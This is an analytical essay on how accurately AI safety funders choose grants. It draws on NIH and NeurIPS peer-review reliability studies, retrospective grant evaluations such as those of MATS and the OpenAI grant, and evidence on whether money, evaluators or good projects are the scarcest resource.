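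Discussion makes reviewers agree without necessarily making them more accurate. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between individual reviewers started at 0.08. After they discussed the applications, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was slightly below zero, so the consensus on an application depended on which panel reviewed it. The same could happen at a funder where an investigator and a manager discuss a proposal before deciding.

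### The NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested its own judgement by sending a sample of papers to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 test, which used 882 papers. The committees did not know which of their papers had a duplicate. They disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them, or 23%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 51%. If both had chosen at random, that figure would have been 77%. Of the papers that one committee rejected, the other accepted only 15%.

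The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59. From that number and the acceptance rate alone, the selection model predicts that each committee would reject 49% of the other's choices, very close to the real figure. In the model, each committee misses about 37% of the papers that belong in the top 23%. This is lower than 49% because both committees make mistakes, so "half the papers would change" does not mean that half the decisions to accept were wrong. The two lists differ from each other more than either differs from the right list.

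The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One picked 29 for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Better reviewing might not remove all this disagreement. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

The next table applies the selection model to these measurements, supposing that each group of reviewers had to choose the best tenth of proposals.

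| Reviewers | Reliability | Correlation with true value | Share of the best tenth missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One NIH reviewer, all applications (Erosheva and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.58 | 62% |
| Three NIH reviewers, all applications (Erosheva and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.78 | 46% |
| Three reviewers, 48 stronger proposals (Forscher and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 71% |
| Four Norwegian funders (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.50–0.65 | 0.71–0.81 | 43–53% |
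| One NeurIPS committee in 2021 (Beygelzimer and colleagues) | 0.59 | 0.77 | 47% |

*Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) makes the same kind of calculation using the share of applications that each agency actually funded. Bartoš and Martinková estimated that the NIH, which funded 18% of the applications in their data, missed about 40% of the best 18%. Among the other agencies, the figure ranged from 18% for one that funded half its applicants to 75% for one that funded 5%. Bartoš and Martinková stress that these are minimum error rates, because the calculation assumes that what reviewers agree on is true quality.

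### Agreement and accuracy

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of two committees that both choose papers by counting each paper's references, and so would make identical but worthless choices.

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first NeurIPS experiment in 2014, checked seven years later how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores barely correlated with later citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, out of 1,264, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying excellent ones. However, citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's worth, and a correlation within the accepted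 group will always look weaker than one across all submissions.

Grant reviewers show a similar pattern. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved money for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. More expertise did not improve agreement.

Evidence on whether review scores predict what a grant will produce is mixed. Among more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse went with about 15% fewer citations, even among researchers with similar records. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) objected that many of those grants had scores too weak to win funding today. Among the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the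 top 20%, it found that scores explained only about 1% of the differences in output. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of those grants, a grant in the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery.

Both findings can be true, since a score may be informative across all applications but much less so within the top fifth. Neither shows how many good projects the NIH rejected, because both cover only grants it made. Fang and colleagues propose that reviewers identify the top fifth of applications and that the agency then choose among them by lottery or according to its priorities. That would save reviewers' time, but it would find more of the best projects only if reviewers' rankings within the top fifth were worse than random.

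### The comparison with start-up investors

Woods argued that if even Y Combinator backs many failures and misses many successes, AI safety funders must do worse. But the selection model counts only misjudged prospects as errors, and an investor with perfect judgement would still back many failures. Suppose each of ten companies has a one-in-ten chance of returning 50 times the money invested, and is otherwise worthless. An investor who knows this should back all ten, and typically nine will fail. Investors can also be right to turn down a company that later succeeds, because companies sometimes succeed even when everything known beforehand suggested very poor prospects. Counting failures and missed successes therefore exaggerates how badly investors judge.

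Woods's argument about feedback is stronger. Investors see how the companies they backed did, and they often learn what became of those they refused, because somebody else invested and the company later went public or was sold. An investor who keeps being taken in by confident founders can notice the pattern and correct for it. When an AI safety funder turns down a project and nobody else funds it, the funder can't see how it would have turned out.

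It is hard to say how much this matters. Start-up investors wait years for results, which always depend partly on luck, so it may take them a long career to learn much. Feedback also helps only with repeated errors, and it cannot supply information that nobody had when the decision was made. Woods's ranking of the two groups is plausible, but her comparison gives no number for either. Investors can lose no more than they put in, so it makes sense for them to take many chances to avoid missing a great company, whereas a grant can do harm beyond the money spent.

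### What carries over to AI safety

The arithmetic applies to any funder that chooses a small share of its applicants using uncertain estimates. The error rates in the table may not apply to AI safety funders, because there are reasons to expect them to do better in some respects and worse in others.

AI safety funders usually know more about an applicant than a scientific reviewer does. NIH reviewers score a written document, while an investigator at Coefficient talks with the applicants and may spend one to three months on a serious proposal. AI safety proposals may also vary more in value than applications for medical research grants, which come mostly from trained scientists. If the true values are further apart, errors of the same size in estimating them lead to fewer wrong decisions.

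On the other hand, fewer people judge each proposal. At Coefficient it is often just two, and a refusal at triage may rest on little more than one investigator's impression. According to the table, a single NIH reviewer would miss 62% of the best tenth of proposals, while three would miss 46%. A colleague who has heard the investigator's case helps less than someone who judges the proposal separately. AI safety funders also disagree about which kinds of work reduce the danger at all. Medical reviewers disagree a great deal too, even though they agree more on what good research looks like.

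The model also covers only proposals that a funder considers. When Coefficient's staff look for someone to start an organisation, they make most of their choices before anybody applies. A strong candidate they never think of isn't counted as a rejection, so the number of missed projects could be higher than any of these percentages implies.

Funders could estimate their own error rate with fairly little effort. Open Philanthropy's staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough to fund, and two of them could have scored the same 100 proposals without discussing them first. The correlation between their scores would show how reliable one evaluator is, and the funder could use that to make a first estimate of how many strong projects it misses. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already collects separate valuations from several people for its S-process, and the Long-Term Future Fund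 averaged its managers' scores, so both may have much of the data they would need. The estimate would be a minimum, because any bias the evaluators share would make their scores look more accurate than they are.

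## Why is it hard to tell whether an AI safety project did good?

AI safety funders often can't tell what a project achieved, even when they paid for it. They can measure how often two evaluators agree on the same proposals, but they can't tell which evaluator is right without knowing what the projects achieved.

### An outcome nobody can observe

Most AI safety projects aim to make a catastrophe less likely, so a successful one leaves no visible event behind. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave $429,770 for research on the global politics of AI by an Oxford group known as GovAI. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, made a rough estimate of what GovAI had achieved by multiplying a chain of guesses. He put the chance that someone would build AI with general human-level abilities before 2030 at 12%. If so, he saw a 30% chance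 that it would happen in Britain, and then a 90% chance that the builder would be DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Finally, he supposed that GovAI had raised the chance of a good result from 50% to 55%:

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.0016

On these guesses, GovAI lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.16 percentage points. Sempere's own total is half that because he also multiplied by the 50% starting chance. The result depends heavily on the last number, which he chose mainly because Allan Dafoe of GovAI had taken a senior strategy job at DeepMind. He thought a better estimate might be anything from less than half a percentage point to more than five, a range that alone changes the result tenfold.

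Waiting to see what happens won't settle whether GovAI helped. Suppose DeepMind does build such a system and all goes well. That outcome was 55% likely if GovAI helped as much as Sempere supposed, and 50% likely if it made no difference, so seeing it should raise the odds that GovAI helped by a factor of only 1.1.

Many projects also work through other people, who may not act until years later. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Sempere (2021) reviewed the fund's early grants in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* and found that the nine videos Miles made over the next two years averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before. He rated the grant more successful than expected. But he thought its value probably depended on whether the videos led viewers to become researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, and he couldn't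 measure that.

Some projects end up far from their original goal. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reports on a team that had been developing statistical methods for complex clinical trials. The team switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out, and two of its members later worked at Anthropic on a paper about the inner workings of language models. An evaluator would have to decide how much of that paper to credit to a grant for better clinical trials.

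### Shared credit and private results

Several organisations can claim credit for the same success. Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly pursue aims their users would not want. One respondent to a 2024 survey by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, wrote that Apollo would not exist without it. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) estimates that the $335,000 its regrantors gave Apollo in late 2023 has had roughly a tenfold return, although Open Philanthropy and SFF had already provided $2 million.

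Adding up each donor's counterfactual impact can give the wrong total. Suppose either of two donors could have kept a project going alone. Each donor's counterfactual impact is then zero, because the other would have paid, even though the project needed one of them. If the project needed both donors, each can claim all of its impact, and their claims add up to twice what it achieved. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids both problems by averaging what each donor adds over every order in which they could have joined. In both examples, it gives each donor half the credit. But it is harder to estimate, and Sempere asked for counterfactual value in his study of the 2018 grants because he found the alternative "a headache".

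Much of the evidence is also private. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), an account of two and a half years at Coefficient, Hazell says that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to publish. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), an audit of 17 training programmes, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Coefficient had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had never published the results.

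Failures stay private too, often for good reasons. Sempere wrote an assessment of each Long-Term Future Fund grant he reviewed, but published only two as examples. He feared that a harsh or mistaken verdict would hurt people who had taken a sensible risk.

### A few projects may account for most of the value

In *Austin's Scores*, Austin describes judging a batch of small forecasting projects after the work was done. He concluded that three accounted for almost all the value, and he remembered doubting two of those three when they applied. One had seemed too geeky to produce anything, and the other had looked like a scam.

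The researchers in Sempere's study of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants also tended to attribute most of the value to a single grant. One attributed 71% of the total value to GovAI, which had received at most 11% of the money.

If value is this concentrated, even a random sample of grants can mislead. Suppose one grant in 50 is outstanding and does most of the good. Someone who reviews 23 grants chosen at random has a 63% chance of seeing no outstanding ones, and might wrongly conclude that the funder has poor judgement. Rejections pose the same problem, since one good project wrongly rejected could matter more than hundreds of sensible refusals.

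### Disagreement about whether an effect is good

People who agree about what a project caused may still disagree about whether it helped. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI model on people's ratings of its answers. They meant it to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots more useful and therefore more profitable. In his exchange with Thomas-Walters, Kidd pointed to serious disagreement over whether the technique has been good or bad for AI safety.

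One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, speaking personally, doubted that anyone trying to improve the long-term future could find actions with more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing more good than harm, because any one action helps only if a long series of assumptions holds. The manager stressed that these numbers were rough. Others in the discussion said alignment research could backfire by drawing researchers away from better ideas, helping companies build more powerful systems, or preventing a small accident that would have prompted governments to act.

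A grant with a 65% chance of doing some good and a 35% chance of doing an equal amount of harm is net positive in expectation, so it can still be worth making. The manager compared a funder's grants to many tosses of a slightly favourable coin. If a funder makes 100 such grants, all equally important and with unrelated results, the good ones will outnumber the bad ones more than 99% of the time.

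But the manager warned that real grants are not independent. If all 100 rest on the same disputed belief, such as that safety staff can change AI companies from within, they may all succeed or fail together, and the chance that they do good overall stays at 65%. A single very harmful grant could also cancel out the good from all the others.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Many people think Open Philanthropy made a harmful grant in March 2017, when it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) says Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from a partnership with OpenAI than from the money itself. Under the partnership, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI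 would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on safety.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted the approval of a funder known for its concern about AI risk.

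A commenter on *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* also saw that implied approval as the main danger, because it might have encouraged safety-minded people to work at OpenAI. But the commenter guessed that having those people there was good on balance, and credited the board seat with making OpenAI pay more attention to alignment.

Critics also object that the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI development. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for it, was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without it. He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit company before 2019. If he is right, refusing the grant might have hastened a change that many critics regret.

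In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, another commenter replied that the $30 million grant could still have mattered. They compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. If OpenAI had no other money, the grant would give it a 26% chance of success. If it already had $100 million, the grant would raise its chance from 63% to 73%. If it already had $1 billion, the grant would make almost no difference. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much other money OpenAI could have raised. Someone pointed out in reply that OpenAI's original backers had offered up to $1 billion, at least in theory.

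The effect of Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board is just as hard to establish. Moskovitz said Karnofsky encouraged the company's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but added that it is difficult to show what difference any director makes. He was also unsure what he could legally share.

Forbes India reports that neither the donors nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI, so the grant has no financial return to weigh against its possible harm. But the nonprofit that received the money is now the OpenAI Foundation, which expects to give more in 2026 than any funder in the table except Coefficient. Nine years after the grant, an evaluator still has to guess at its main effects before deciding whether they were good.

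### What evaluators measure instead

Evaluators often fall back on results they can count, such as publications. In the 2024 MATS survey, 68% of the alumni had published alignment research. But the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which can be anything from a quick note to a major result. Counting publications also misses research that stays inside a company.

Later funding can also be a misleading sign that a project did good. Manifund based its tenfold return for Apollo on an estimate that the company raised about $20 million in 2026. Investors pay for expected profit, which may have little to do with reducing risk. Donors may also copy one another, and if they do, a second grant adds little evidence that the first was wise.

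Expert ratings avoid some of these problems, but experts often form one general impression and apply it to everything. Mentors at MATS rate their fellows on four qualities, and *MATS fellow selection* (2026) found that a single measure of overall quality explained 60–70% of the variation in those scores. Experts may also share a bias. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* complained that respondents valued a 5% improvement in American AI policy about as highly as 13 more technical academics. The commenter, who admitted to being biased, thought this greatly underrated the American government.

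Austin found that he mostly asked whether each forecasting project had delivered what it promised. When he tried to put a dollar value on the results, how much they had cost to produce influenced his estimate. He could imagine someone persuading him to double or halve any of his valuations.

### What the MATS figures show

MATS is one of Coefficient's favourite examples of a small grant that succeeded. Hazell quotes Berger recalling a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when what became MATS was a side project of people connected with a student initiative at Stanford. The programme had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records about $1 million more for the second cohort. By summer 2026, about 2,200 people were applying for roughly 120 places. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni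 now work full-time in AI safety and security.

That figure suggests that MATS picks people who stay in the field, but it doesn't show how many of them would have entered it anyway. Even the share who stay is uncertain. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, more than a third of them independently. But only 72 alumni replied, 46% of the total. If none of the others worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a later survey, warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond and treats its results as an upper bound.

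Some fellows were clearly committed already, since 30% said in the 2024 survey that they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that such people were the most likely to enter alignment research on their own, so MATS may be crediting its training with results that come from its skill at choosing people. When MATS scholars were asked what they might otherwise have done in the winter of 2023–24, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% mentioned it with one.

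Kidd replied that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, even if they would have arrived eventually. Some evidence suggests that it speeds people up, since 24% of the 2024 respondents said MATS had sped up a publication by at least a month. But these answers are the alumni's own guesses about what would have happened without the programme.

A comparison group would help. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes had published one, and proposes comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed out. Suppose 80% of those who won a place worked in AI safety 18 months later, against 60% of those who missed out. The programme would then have added about 20 people to the field for every 100 it trained, because about 60 would have worked in it anyway.

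MATS already has most of the data it would need to compare the applicants it accepted with those it waitlisted. In 2026 it offered about 120 places and waitlisted another 63 applicants. With groups of that size, luck could move the measured gap by about 14 percentage points either way, so one cohort could reveal a difference of 20 points but not one of 5. The two groups may also be quite similar, since *MATS fellow selection* reports that applications explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort.

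The comparison would have limits even with more people. Some applicants who missed out would join another programme, so the gap between the two groups would partly measure how much better MATS is than its rivals. One commenter, who works on a similar course, said the course exists mainly for its best three participants out of 15, and the comparison would provide little information about people like them. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, but neither had data on this.

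Judging whether the programme did good would also require employers to say whether an equally good candidate would have filled the job a MATS graduate took. If so, the programme has helped the graduate without adding to the field. The value of the job itself may also be disputed if it is at a company building powerful AI. The Long-Term Future Fund manager thought that safety work at such companies was probably valuable, but that reasonable people could disagree.

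Science funders have made similar comparisons on a much larger scale. FNR, Luxembourg's national research fund, contributed to a study of more than 109,000 applications to six funders. The researchers examined whether early success helps applicants win more grants later, and whether an early rejection can lead some applicants to do better work.

### Retrospective evaluations of grants

A few people have evaluated past AI safety grants, or broader sets of grants that include them. None of the evaluations below followed up on declined applicants.

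| Subject | Sample | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund grants, 2018–19 (Sempere) | 23 grants worth $803,650 | Brief online searches by one person | 11 met or beat expectations, 6 fell short, 6 unclear |
| Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, 2018 (Sempere) | 9 grants | Six researchers compared the grants' value | Many put most of the value in one grant |
| Alumni of MATS, 2021–23 (MATS) | 72 people | Voluntary survey | 78% working on alignment |

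Sempere's results for the Long-Term Future Fund are hard to interpret. Between 48% and 74% of the grants met expectations, depending on how six grants he couldn't judge turned out. Those six received 36% of the money, and he later learned that some had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work. He was disappointed by the success rate, but one reader thought it was so high that the fund might be taking too few risks. Both reactions are reasonable because the success rate doesn't account for how large the successes were or which projects the fund turned down in favor of them.

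In the study of the 2018 grants, researchers often disagreed even with their own earlier estimates. Each researcher first estimated the grants' values by comparing them in pairs, then estimated them again by comparing groups of grants with a common reference point, such as a year of Paul Christiano's work. Each estimate was a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. In many cases, one person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap.

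After an hour of discussion, the researchers' final ranges mostly overlapped, which Sempere took as weak evidence that they were accurate. They still disagreed about how harmful some grants might have been. The exercise took 20 to 40 hours, and he estimated that 0.5 to 2 full-time staff could evaluate every grant in the effective altruism movement this way.

Open Philanthropy has also checked its staff's forecasts across all the causes it funds. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions about grants they recommended, such as a 70% chance that a group would reach a milestone within a year. By March 2022, they had scored 743 of these as true or false. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each forecast and the result, counting a true prediction as 1 and a false one as 0. Open Philanthropy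 scored 0.217, compared with 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

The staff's probabilities were mostly reliable, in that things they called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. The exception was forecasts above 90%, which came true just over half the time, though there were only eight of them. The staff were much worse at telling which events would happen and which wouldn't. They usually spent only seconds or minutes on a forecast, and they generally scored their own forecasts.

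These forecasts also covered hiring, renewals and other events that are easy to check. Even a perfect score would not show that a grant had made AI safer. Longer-term forecasts are harder to use as a test because people often state them too vaguely for anyone to judge (Muehlhauser, 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*).

### Doubts about rejections and about rejected projects

A funder has little direct evidence that its refusals are right. Austin learned that he had misjudged two of the best forecasting projects only because they went ahead despite his doubts. In 2019, a grantmaker could have given sensible reasons for turning down the project that became MATS, which had no permanent staff and had not yet trained anyone. If nobody else had funded it, that grantmaker might never have learned how much good the refusal had prevented.

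Critics have the same problem, and they usually have less information than the funder, who may have talked with the applicants. The success of MATS doesn't show that most small student projects deserve money, because the ones that came to nothing attract much less attention. If informed people still can't agree after nine years on whether the grant to OpenAI did good, a critic shouldn't be very sure about a plan that nobody has tried.

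A selective funder with little evidence about a project should usually decline it, even though some of the projects it turns down will be excellent. But even if Woods was right, she could not have answered Parikh's request for examples with much confidence.

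## Which is scarcest: money, people to evaluate projects, or good projects?

A funder may reject a project because it has run out of money, has nobody free to evaluate the proposal, or has evaluated it and thought it too weak. AI safety funders have given each of these reasons at different times since 2021. The remedy depends on which is right. If evaluators are scarce, for example, new donations will go unspent until somebody has time to evaluate proposals.

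### How to tell the shortages apart

Suppose a funder receives 400 proposals a year, each asking for $500,000. Staff have to investigate about two proposals to find one that meets the funder's standard. The table shows what happens when the funder is short of money, evaluators, or good projects but has enough of the other two.

| What is short | Budget | Investigations staff can do | Proposals that clear the bar | Grants | Good proposals lost | Money left |
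|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $30M | 200 | 100 | 60 | 40 | $0 |
| Evaluators | $50M | 120 | 100 | 60 | 40 | $20M |
| Good projects | $50M | 200 | 60 | 60 | 0 | $20M |

The number of grants is the smallest of three quantities: the budget divided by the cost of a grant, half the number of investigations, and the number of proposals that are good enough to fund. Whichever is smallest, an outsider sees the same 60 grants and 340 rejections.

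The three shortages would look different to a funder's staff. If money is scarce, they can name the projects they wanted to fund but couldn't, and they will probably raise their bar. If staff time is scarce, proposals pile up and staff reject some after a glance, so they can't name the good projects they missed. If good projects are scarce, a search for missed opportunities will find very little.

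A funder with money left over may be short of good projects, short of evaluators, or saving on purpose. It can also create a shortage of good projects by setting its bar too high, since more of the 400 proposals would pass a lower one. Adding evaluators is a better test of what is scarce than looking at leftover money. If twice as many evaluators make twice as many grants of the same quality, the funder was short of evaluators.

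### Money runs short in 2023

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has served three times as a part-time evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that in 2021 he struggled to find applications worth funding. For several years, grantmakers also told the alignment researcher John Wentworth that they could fund every project they found promising and still have money left over.

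Wentworth reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that this had changed by July 2023. He had heard that a new funder, Lightspeed Grants, received far more promising applications than it could pay for, and that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was also short of money. His evidence was casual conversations, but one commenter gave a plausible reason for the shortage: FTX's money and low bar had encouraged many people to start projects, and those people still needed funding after FTX collapsed.

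The Long-Term Future Fund's own figures support Wentworth. Before the fund first raised its bar for grants in November 2022, it had never spent as much as $7.5 million in six months. In August 2023 it estimated that the old bar would let through about that much in six months, because applications had become better and more numerous. By then the fund also had less money.

Zhang and Parikh (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, estimated that the LTFF would be $4.1 million short of the $6.2 million it wanted for six months. That budget was $1 million a month for grants, plus $200,000 in total towards running costs. The fund expected $700,000 from individual donors. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 40% of the fund's money in 2022, had replaced its fixed grants with a temporary offer to add $2 for every $1 that others gave, which brought the expected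 total to $2.1 million.

The fund's evaluators saw good projects that it was about to miss for lack of money. Lawrence Chan wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of AI safety applications he had just assessed, far more than the fund could afford. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Many came from people who had just finished the MATS training programme and needed money to continue their research. Parikh guessed that $100 then was as useful to the fund as $140 three months later. A reader found this hard to believe, and asked why the fund didn't pay half of each grant at once and the rest when larger donors arrived.

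The appeal helped, and by 13 September donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, which Open Philanthropy's match raised to $3.3 million. The fund could now spend about $550,000 a month. Zhang no longer considered it severely short of money for the next six months, though it could still have used another $450,000 a month.

This is good evidence that a shortage of money caused rejections, because the evaluators had read the applications and wanted to fund them. The shortage was at one fund, though, and Open Philanthropy had far more to spend.

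Commenters on Wentworth's post disagreed about what limited Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. One had asked its staff at a conference and heard that they didn't have enough qualified AI safety grantmakers. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy had recently raised its bar, as a funder would if it were short of money. Both can be true, since a funder that budgets for decades can also have too few specialists. It would then reject some projects under the higher bar and leave others unexamined.

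The LTFF was short of evaluators as well. Its grants rose from 34 in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023, and Bergal, who chaired the fund, thought it had failed to stay fast and reliable as it grew. It often could not answer urgent applications in time, a problem that more donations would not have fixed.

### Open Philanthropy looks for what it missed

Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed with a critic that the organisation had funded too little technical safety work because it had too few people to investigate grants. It had struggled to hire technical specialists. But he said that when his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found. Favaloro was setting up a new team at the time and expected to publish an open call for applications within months.

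Favaloro's remark matters because funders seldom look for opportunities they missed. If dozens of excellent projects had been waiting for money, the search should have found more of them. But he gave no count and didn't describe the method, and Open Philanthropy may have asked people who tend to overlook the same projects it does. A shortage of evaluators can also make ready projects scarce, because few people write a detailed plan for a new laboratory when the largest funder has no open call and hardly anyone to read it.

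A good project can begin as a much less impressive proposal, as the company Theorem did. In late 2024 Jason Gross asked Jake Mendel, a new grantmaker on the technical team, for $10,000 of computing time for one experiment. Mendel talked with him several times and urged him to plan something bigger. Gross and Rajashree Agrawal eventually received $1 million and founded Theorem, which works on mathematically proving that software does what it should. They told Mendel they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. A search for excellent, ready projects would have missed them, because Gross started with only a request for $10,000.

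*Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel 2025) also describes something close to a test of adding evaluators. The technical team tripled in size in a year and made roughly three times as many grants. Its giving rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team thought its grants still did about as much good per dollar, both the best ones and those close to the funding bar. If the team had already been funding nearly every good project, the new staff would probably have had to fund weaker ones.

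This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because the team judged its own grants before anyone could know how they had turned out, and because the field grew and an open call brought in more proposals that same year. Still, the team did not run out of projects it thought worth funding, so a shortage of good projects probably doesn't explain its earlier low spending.

According to a colleague of Mendel's, the team made fewer grants for theoretical work and for interpretability (research on the inner workings of AI models) before Mendel joined, because nobody there knew those areas well. Mendel could evaluate such proposals faster and defend them to senior staff. He wrote that when Coefficient neglects some kind of work, it is often because the team has had no time to think about it or can't tell good proposals from bad. A strong proposal in a field where the funder has no expert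 may therefore fail even if the team as a whole has time to spare.

### Good proposals turned down for lack of staff

Hazell, who left Coefficient's AI governance team in early 2026, gives the most direct testimony. He regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the bar "get rejected outright or sit in the queue longer than they should have", mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He said rejections were especially hard to deliver when the main reason was a lack of staff time rather than the quality of the idea.

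This supports part of Woods's claim, and it comes from someone who had been on the funder's side of the decision. But "plausibly" is an important qualification, because these proposals had not been fully investigated and some would have failed. Hazell also gave no numbers, so his account could describe ten such cases a year or a hundred. He was writing to persuade people to become grantmakers and was about to join another funder, Astralis. He therefore had a reason to stress the shortage, but hardly one to invent rejections by an employer he still admired.

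Hazell estimated that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He made the estimate in 20 minutes and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and similar roles, he got 70 to 90. Funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, so each of the 30 to 60 would be responsible for between $31 million and $62 million. Staffing has grown more slowly than funding. Hazell estimated from old team pages that Coefficient's programme staff for global catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 in the three years to the end of 2025. Its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding are set to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026.

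SFF's evaluators were short of both time and money by then. Mowshowitz found plenty of worthy applicants in 2024 and even more in 2025, when many were outgrowing what SFF could support. In both years he worked well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every application that looked exciting, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. The change since 2021 is one person's impression, and his standards may have changed too. But it fits the LTFF's figures, which also show more good applications arriving by 2023.

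### Closing a call to look for founders

Coefficient Giving had a public call for AI governance proposals. Applicants could describe their idea in a form that took about an hour, and most could expect a first answer within a week. Coefficient closed the call on 25 January 2026 because, according to its *Request for Proposals*, it wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling critical gaps themselves. It expected its total giving in the area to keep growing.

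Muehlhauser, whose team ran the call, had explained the reasoning for it a few weeks earlier in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025). He thought most of the activities that would help the world through the arrival of powerful AI had no significant project working on them, mainly because funders received no promising applications for them. His examples included technology to verify international AI treaties, better systems for reporting AI incidents, and policy work in neglected countries.

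A funder can have too many good proposals in one area and none in another. Muehlhauser's team had too few projects in the gaps it cared about most, and too few staff to fill those gaps and read the proposals it received.

A rough calculation shows the team's tradeoff between investigating proposals and creating organisations. Suppose again that a grant must do at least 10 units of good per $1 million, that investigating a $1 million proposal takes 50 hours, and that half the investigated proposals pass and do 12 units each. In 300 hours, an investigator can examine six proposals and fund three, which together do 6 units more than the minimum required for $3 million. If the investigator spends those hours creating one new $1 million organisation instead, it must do at least 16 units for the time to be as well spent. If only one such attempt in three produces a working organisation, that organisation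 must do at least 28.

Whenever the investigator searches for a founder, the funder misses three proposals that would have cleared its bar. These proposals count as wrongful rejections even if the search was the better use of the investigator's time. Under this policy, some good applicants will miss out on funding however accurately the funder judges proposals, and appealing on the merits would not help them.

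Coefficient has published little about how well active grantmaking works, so it is hard to judge whether its choice was right. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser's May 2026 recruitment post, claims strong success but doesn't list the organisations his team created or compare them with ordinary grants. In the comments, Aaron Scher called this the key question for anyone thinking of joining, and said he had not seen evidence to justify confidence. He expected active grantmaking to be very hard, since building up a field usually is. Another commenter, Buhl, who had worked at an organisation that helps start new projects, said from experience that founding one thing yourself usually achieves more than getting others to found two, because it is hard to pass on a vision and most people talented enough are already doing something as good. One reader offered Scher a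 few possible successes, mostly from outside Coefficient, but nobody from Coefficient answered him.

### Why can part-time evaluators place millions?

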